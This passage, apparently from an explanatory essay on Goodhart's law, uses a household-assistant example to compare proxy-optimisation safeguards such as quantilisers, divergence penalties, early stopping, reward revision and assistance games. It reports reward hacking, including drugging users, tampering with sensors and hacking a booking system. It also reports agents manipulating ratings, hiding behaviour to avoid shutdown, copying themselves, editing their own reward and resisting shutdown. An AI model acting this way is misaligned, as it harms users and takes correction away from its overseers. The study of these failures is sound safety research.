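Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true value. Let *r* be the correlation between M and V under the trusted policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in M − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

In the household's ordinary weeks, *r* is about 0.85. For a quantiliser, χ² is at most 1/*q* − 1, so with *q* = 0.2 it is 4. The score then rises by 1.98 standard deviations. By the theorem, V must rise by at least 11 points, and it rises by almost 19. With *q* = 0.05, χ² is 19, and the theorem's lower bound is a fall in V of about two points. V in fact rises by 14, but the family could not have known that from the correlation.

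Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulations where maximising the proxy leads to bad results.

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed instead of travel time. Self-driving cars learn to block the slip road so that traffic on the motorway flows freely.
- In a pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- For a patient with diabetes, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over health.
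- For a chatbot, a small reward model stands in for a larger one.
- In a garden, a robot should water tomatoes but also earns points for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table shows median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
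|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The advantage of penalizing states as well as actions is clearest in the diabetes task. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone barely increases when this happens, and it did no better than the trusted policy. The penalty on states and actions achieved most of the possible improvement, though in the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth. For the chatbot, each answer is a single step, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and only the choice of divergence differs.

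These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case, which a designer normally can't observe. The χ² penalties performed well over a wider range of strengths, so a reasonable guess is more likely to work. They are also harder to apply, because nobody can directly calculate how often a complex policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second model to estimate it.

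### Stopping early

A designer can stop the optimisation before true value begins to fall, instead of adding a penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why this fall happens. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. When these frequencies are used as coordinates, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Average score rises fastest in one direction through the shape, and average true value rises fastest in another. θ is the angle between these two directions.

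If θ is less than 90°, moving in the direction of the score also raises true value. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and can only slide along it. It slides in whichever direction still raises the score, and if that direction is more than 90° from the direction of true value, true value falls.

Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the direction of the score. Each unit of movement then raises the score by cos φ times the maximum possible. The direction of true value is within θ of the score's, so it could be as much as φ + θ from the direction of movement. True value could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The designer therefore stops when the gain in score per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the maximum possible.

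The same reasoning applies to the calm and autonomy example, though its edge is curved instead of flat. The score is calm and V is calm plus autonomy, so θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. The assistant moves from (6, 6) to the edge at (8, 6), gaining one point of calm per unit of movement. Each further unit along the edge would add only 0.6 points of calm and take away 0.8 points of autonomy. Since 0.6 is less than 0.71, the rule stops the assistant at (8, 6), where V is 14, the highest value on its route.

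The family would have to estimate θ, and the guarantee holds only if the estimate is not too low. With an estimate of 30°, the assistant would stop at about (8.66, 5), where V is 13.7. With an estimate of 10°, it would continue to about (9.85, 1.74), where V is 11.6, below the starting value of 12. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from experts' judgements of true value.

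The rule was tested in many small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule stops optimization as soon as going further would do worse on any possible goal within θ, even if it would do better on most of them. On average, this gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. Since about four in five cases had no fall to prevent, that loss is hard to justify unless a fall would be very serious.

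### Enough instead of the most

When people choose a holiday or a sofa, they usually stop looking once they find one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A satisficing assistant would accept any plan whose score reached a set level.

The level alone does not rule out extreme plans. If the family sets it at 240, the score it would consider a success, only the silent and sedated weeks qualify. If it sets the level at 220, good weeks qualify too, but so does sedation, which may take less effort to arrange. The assistant could also hand the job to a maximiser, a program told to get the highest score it can, because that is a very reliable way to reach 220. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this, provided that delegating to a maximiser is very unusual in the base distribution. That condition becomes harder to meet as more families delegate to software.

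The result depends on how the assistant chooses among the acceptable plans. If it picks them in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary life, a level of 220 gives the same result as the quantiliser with *q* = 0.2. Raising the level then has the same effect as lowering *q*. When errors are heavy-tailed, this can bring the average true value of acceptable plans back to where it started.

An upper limit on the score helps more. The SatisfIA project works on agents that aim for a range of scores, called an aspiration. If the family asked for every week to score between 215 and 235, only good weeks would qualify. The range must apply to each week rather than to the average, because alternating ordinary and sedated weeks averages about 224. The family would also need a reason to suspect scores above 235. Otherwise, the limit would exclude excellent weeks as readily as sedated ones.

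### Some pressure is better than none

A little optimisation can help even when the score is very poor. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. In their model, an agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. The agent then learns how the environment works and shifts towards policies with higher scores, under a KL penalty. However tightly the information in the score is limited, there is some score within that limit that improves on the agent's starting performance when pursued at some level of pressure. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

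Marklund and colleagues prove that some small amount of pressure helps when the score is a very faint copy of the true goal plus random noise. With this score, the slope of true value at zero pressure is positive because it is proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value. At the other extreme, their earlier theorem shows that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its score contains an enormous amount of information. When both results apply, some intermediate level of pressure is better than either no pressure or too much.

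Neither result locates that level, and the household example shows why the slope at zero pressure can't. The slope of average V there is the covariance of M and V, which is 129. Ordinary and good weeks contribute 141 to this, while silent and sedated weeks subtract only 12 because they are so rare. Yet those rare weeks cause average V to peak when *k* is about 0.065 and then collapse. A family that began cautiously would see real improvement but learn almost nothing about how far it could safely go. The theorem also guarantees only that some score works, not that the family's own score would.

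### What restraint costs

Restraint gives up real benefits when the score is good, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that if the true quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, even with a perfect judge. The best of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. But picking the top answer can make a harmful one up to N times as likely, and that limit is 50 times higher with 1,000 answers than with 20. If quality has a heavy upper tail, the best option may be worth far more than the twentieth best, and restraint gives up much more.

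Competition makes restraint harder to maintain. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.05 must sample about 20 plans for each one it uses, and halving *q* doubles that number. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a lot of sampling for little optimisation, and that a developer would probably get more capability by training a bigger model for longer. Households may also prefer whichever assistant reports the best results. An assistant using *q* = 0.2 would show Ruth and Owen an average score of 227, while their neighbours' unrestrained assistant showed 257.

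Some researchers are looking for methods that restrict the system less. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn. Its method instead steers training towards policies whose score hardly changes when the policy changes slightly, because, it argues, the proxy tends to be more accurate there. This lets the model move further from its starting point, but removes the simple assurance that it will behave much as it did before.

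Quantilisers and penalties for departing from a trusted policy also need a safe baseline, which must contain good plans and whose harmful plans must be rare or low-scoring. Records of what very capable agents do might contain better plans than the family's own, but also more dangerous ones. The family's habits may not be safe either. If Kit had already learned to keep quiet and 30% of the family's ordinary weeks were silent, silent and sedated weeks would fill the top fifth by score, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.2 would never choose a good week.

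## Revising the score as the household responds

Ruth, Owen and Kit could also treat their score as a draft. The assistant would try to raise it for a few weeks, and the family would report how things were going and revise the score before much had gone wrong.

### Two levels of optimisation

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes building this kind of revision into AI agents. Developers often reward an agent based on what a person thinks of its action before anyone has seen the consequences. Silver and Sutton argue that such an agent can't discover strategies its judges underrate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the agent acts. People can supply these too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which should be a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

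In their example, a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps into a reward. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust how the network combines the readings. With a simple weighted sum in place of the network, the two levels are:

- Lower level: the assistant chooses the plan *a* with the highest score Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ(*a*), where *m*ᵢ(*a*) is reading *i* under that plan and *w*ᵢ is its weight.
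- Upper level: the system changes the weights to raise F(*a*), the user's satisfaction with the plan that those weights lead to.

Suppose Ruth asks for help with her fitness and the assistant has three plans for her evenings. The readings for heart rate, sleep and steps each run from 0 to 100. Their respective weights are 1, 1 and 1 in round 1; 0.5, 2 and 0.5 in round 2; and 0.5, 1.5 and 1 in round 3.

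| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score | Ruth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk every evening | 80 | 60 | 95 | **235** | 207.5 | 225 | 50 |
| In bed by nine | 65 | 95 | 40 | 200 | **242.5** | 215 | 60 |
| Walk to college, usual bedtime | 75 | 80 | 70 | 225 | 232.5 | **227.5** | 80 |

In round 1 the long walks score highest, but Ruth rates them 50 because they leave her no time to study. The system then doubles the weight on sleep and halves the other weights. The new weights put her in bed by nine, which she likes only slightly better. The third set of weights favours walking to college, and her rating rises to 80.

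No reading measured her studying, so the original score would never have included it. But her studying affected her ratings, and a few of those were enough to redirect months of planning. Silver and Sutton hope for this kind of result, in which a small amount of human data guides a large amount of autonomous learning.

But reweighting has limits. If walking to college had scored five points lower on every reading, no positive weights would have ranked it first, however much Ruth liked it. A neural network could draw finer distinctions than a weighted sum, but would probably need more ratings to learn them.

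Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach. Silver is now pursuing the broader programme commercially. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company, valued at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

### The rating is a proxy too

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but thinks this way of steering it will fail. At the lower level, he argues, an agent rewarded for the steps a tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off.

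The upper level is meant to catch such things. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system making too many paperclips would change course once it received signals of people's distress, but that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the system could also raise its reward by forcing or altering people so that they gave better feedback and showed less distress. Reported satisfaction is a proxy for wellbeing, as steps are for fitness. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the readings as a means of maximising it.

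Revising the score can go wrong even if nobody tampers with a rating. Suppose the family removes satisfaction from its score and instead uses it at the upper level, to set the weights on health and calm. The assistant can still bring about the good week, the silent week or the sedated week, with the same readings and ratings as before.

| Round | Weight on health | Weight on calm | Week with the highest score | Sunday rating | V |
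|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Sedated | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | Good | 88 | 85 |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | Sedated | 90 | 15 |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Silent | 92 | 25 |

The search ends at round 4 because no other weights lead to a higher rating. The system had found the good week in round 2 but discarded it because its rating was two points lower than the sedated week's.

Revision also gives an assistant that plans ahead a reason to influence the ratings. Ruth's long walks earn it 235 points a round under the original weights. Once her low ratings have changed the weights, its best plan earns only 227.5. It would score higher by talking her into liking the walks, much as chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to talk users out of bookings the chatbots couldn't make. An assistant that considers only the current round has no such reason. Byrnes considers such short-term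 goals, for example improving someone's fitness over the next hour, but objects that they give up the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive.

His main objection is to the options the upper level chooses from. He imagines a small learning system that sets the weights on 100 measurements, guided by a person with a "good" button and a "bad" button. If every set of weights leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit", but acknowledges that he may have misread a brief description.

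Whether every option is dangerous depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that could only rearrange Ruth's evenings had at least one safe set of weights. If it can also order sedatives and move sensors, it can make a bad week produce readings that score well under whatever weights are in use, and Byrnes is then probably right.

### When correction stops working

Developers already revise rewards by hand. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward or training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working and making money for quite a while.

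Byrnes expects revising the reward to fail once agents plan well enough to treat the programmers as an obstacle. An agent that expects people to switch it off for some behaviour has a reason to hide that behaviour. There might be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes thinks developers would probably train those away and count that as a success. Revision would also come too late if the agent had already copied itself to another computer.

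An agent may also resist having its score revised. Many people refuse an addictive drug they would enjoy, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes compares to editing one's own reward function. Programmers would find it very hard to steer an agent that edited its reward to fit what it already valued.

This argument concerns future agents that learn almost all their behaviour by reinforcement. Byrnes accepted that kindness in the language models of 2025 was some evidence that they were really good-natured, because they had learned most of their behaviour from human writing. The argument therefore applies less directly to a household assistant built on such a model, though it becomes more relevant as reinforcement shapes more of the assistant's behaviour.

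A commenter on the post argued that developers might fix part of the problem anyway, because an AI that writes papers that look good but are wrong isn't very capable, and they couldn't make progress without fixing much of this fault. Byrnes answered that developers could more easily give people a reward button, tell them to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it, and add an undo option that reverses the training if they do regret it. People wouldn't need to understand the AI's work to judge the result, just as anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. He thinks this would work until the AI could seize the button. It would be good enough for earning money, which people can check in a bank account, but not for research on AI safety, where wrong arguments often convince people.

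Another commenter expected repairs to hold in every case anyone tests and then fail in more extreme ones. On this view, the important factor is how capable AI is when the repairs fail, since an early failure would force companies to take the problem seriously. A further reply doubted that it would, arguing that companies haven't learned from earlier failures.

A delayed button would partly suit the household. If Owen's Sunday rating counted only when he confirmed it a month later, the assistant would gain nothing from flattery he had seen through by then. But he would still confirm his high ratings for the silent weeks, because he can't tell what Kit has decided not to say the way he can tell whether an umbrella works.

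### Scoring what matters most at the moment

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a fixed score drives the attributes it leaves out to their lower bounds, also prove that a changing score can lead to the best feasible state. Their rule uses the sensitivity of each attribute, which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂V/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

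Each round has three steps.

1. Find the attributes with the highest and the lowest sensitivity.
2. Build a score from those two alone, with the correct exchange rate between them, and keep all the other attributes fixed.
3. Let the assistant raise this score, then measure the sensitivities again.

Suppose the household has three attributes: calm, health and autonomy. V is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 147, so the best state has 7 of each and a V of 21. An attribute at level *s* then has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), so the attribute the family has least of is the most sensitive.

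| Round | In the score | Calm | Health | Autonomy | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 11 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | Calm and autonomy | 7.81 | 5 | 7.81 | 20.62 |
| 2 | Calm and health | 6.56 | 6.56 | 7.81 | 20.93 |
| 3 | Calm and autonomy | 7.21 | 6.56 | 7.21 | 20.98 |

No round can reduce V, because the score rises by exactly as much as V while everything else stays fixed. V also can't exceed its highest feasible level, so it must converge. At the limit, all the resources are in use and all the sensitivities equal the same number α. Otherwise, using spare resources or moving some from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one would raise V further.

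Call this final state *s*\*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that V is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that each further gain is worth no more than the last and uses at least as many resources. For any other feasible state *s*′,

V(*s*′) − V(*s*\*) ≤ Σ (*s*′ᵢ − *s*\*ᵢ) ∂V/∂*s*ᵢ = α Σ (*s*′ᵢ − *s*\*ᵢ) ∂C/∂*s*ᵢ ≤ α(C(*s*′) − C(*s*\*)) ≤ 0

with the derivatives taken at *s*\*. No feasible state is therefore better than *s*\*.

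The rule requires the family to be able to measure every attribute, because any of them could become the most or least sensitive. The family also needs the right exchange rate for each pair, and the assistant has to hold everything else steady, including things nobody has thought to list. Neth objects that sensitivities can't be measured without measuring true value, and that people who could measure everything would hardly need a proxy.

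If the family picks the wrong pair of attributes, progress is slower but V still can't fall. Failing to hold the other attributes fixed is much worse. From the best state, an assistant that scored only calm and health and was free to reduce autonomy would reduce it to 0, and V would drop from 21 to about 17.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the case without that restriction. If the assistant may waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of autonomy for a tiny gain in calm, and the only instruction with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, a score made up of the most sensitive attributes improves V, but only close to the starting state, so the family has to revise the score often relative to how fast the assistant changes their lives. The guarantee also ends when the next attribute on the list becomes as sensitive as those in the score,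 which can happen well short of the best state.

### Stopping when life gets worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The family builds the best score it can and lets the assistant pursue it. If life starts getting worse, they stop, look for a better score and try again. They only need to tell whether V is rising or falling, not measure it. The guarantee is weaker, because the process may never reach the best state and V may fall as soon as the process begins.

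In the earlier example where the assistant trades autonomy for calm month by month, V falls from 14 to just below its starting level of 12 in three months. A family that notices the decline after one month stops at 13.4. But if the loss of autonomy takes two more months to become noticeable, perhaps because Kit's friends keep inviting her for a while, the family stops only after the third month and would have done better without the assistant.

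People also misjudge whether things are getting better or worse. If the family gets the direction wrong one month in five, it has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm during six months of real improvement. Waiting for two bad months in a row reduces that to 16%, but a real decline then always lasts at least two months before raising an alarm, and has a 36% chance of lasting longer.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. Neth points out that the optimisation may be helping while something unrelated makes things worse. A bad May could be due to the assistant or to Kit's exams. The family could switch the assistant off in randomly chosen months and compare them with the others, but this would take a long time, and a habit of keeping quiet would persist through the months off. Kit is also best placed to notice the silence, but she has learned not to complain.

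The family must also be able to switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist being shut down, though it's unclear how much of that is role-play. He thinks it is arguably easier to ensure that a system can be switched off than to find the best score for every state. That seems right for software that runs a calendar. He adds that in public policy, laws and institutions may keep a failing measure in place after everyone has noticed that it is failing.

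### An assistant that is unsure of the goal

An assistance game gives the machine an incentive to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, updates those probabilities as it observes the person's actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

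Suppose the assistant is thinking of declining an invitation for Kit. It believes there is an 80% chance that declining would be worth 10 points to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −20. Declining without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. Asking Kit and doing as she says is worth 8, because she would veto the refusal whenever it was bad for her. The assistant therefore asks, and for the same reason it would not object to her having an off switch. But if Kit gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth only 8 − 12*e*. An assistant that thinks she is wrong more than a third of the time will decline the invitation without asking her.

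A wrong model of people can also make the assistant sure of the wrong goal. Suppose it starts out thinking Kit is equally likely to be happy staying in or to prefer going out. It assumes that she would never complain if she were happy, and that she would complain in half of all weeks if she weren't. After eight weeks without a complaint, it puts the chance that she is unhappy at 1 in 257. But if Kit were unhappy, she would actually complain in only one week in fifty, because complaints lead to a family meeting. With that figure, the same eight weeks would leave the chance at 46%. More quiet weeks would make the assistant even more certain that she is happy, so it would see no reason to ask her.

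Uncertainty about the model helps somewhat. If the assistant had allowed a 10% chance that Kit was afraid to complain, its estimated probability that she was unhappy would still be about 8% after eight weeks. That may be enough to make it worth asking, but someone would have had to think of fear as a possibility.

Anca Dragan makes a similar distinction in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. People may like a few emojis in an answer, and a reward model that settles on one explanation can end up scoring more emojis as always better. A model that stayed uncertain would remain unsure about large numbers of them, because it had no evidence about those cases. But if people's feedback is systematically biased, she says, the machine will infer badly wrong goals anyway. In one of her examples, someone asks an AI for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the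 booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user, who sees only a reservation, gives it a thumbs-up.

Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards. She now thinks a language model would know better, and that the difficulty is turning this knowledge into the training objective. Asking the model directly was unreliable when she gave the talk. One model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy. It refused when it had to explain its answer, but agreed when it could only say yes or no. Newer models may well be more consistent.

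Online preference learning applies continual correction to reward models. Developers collect new comparisons throughout training, so people judge what the system does now as well as what it did at the start. In 2017 Paul Christiano and five colleagues tested collecting comparisons only at the beginning. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A person watching those rallies could easily have corrected the fault.

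New feedback doesn't correct a fault that people like, as the simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If the assistant filled every Saturday with quiet activities, Ruth could report her boredom within weeks through regular comparisons. But the same comparisons would reinforce Kit's silence for as long as her parents preferred the weeks without arguments.
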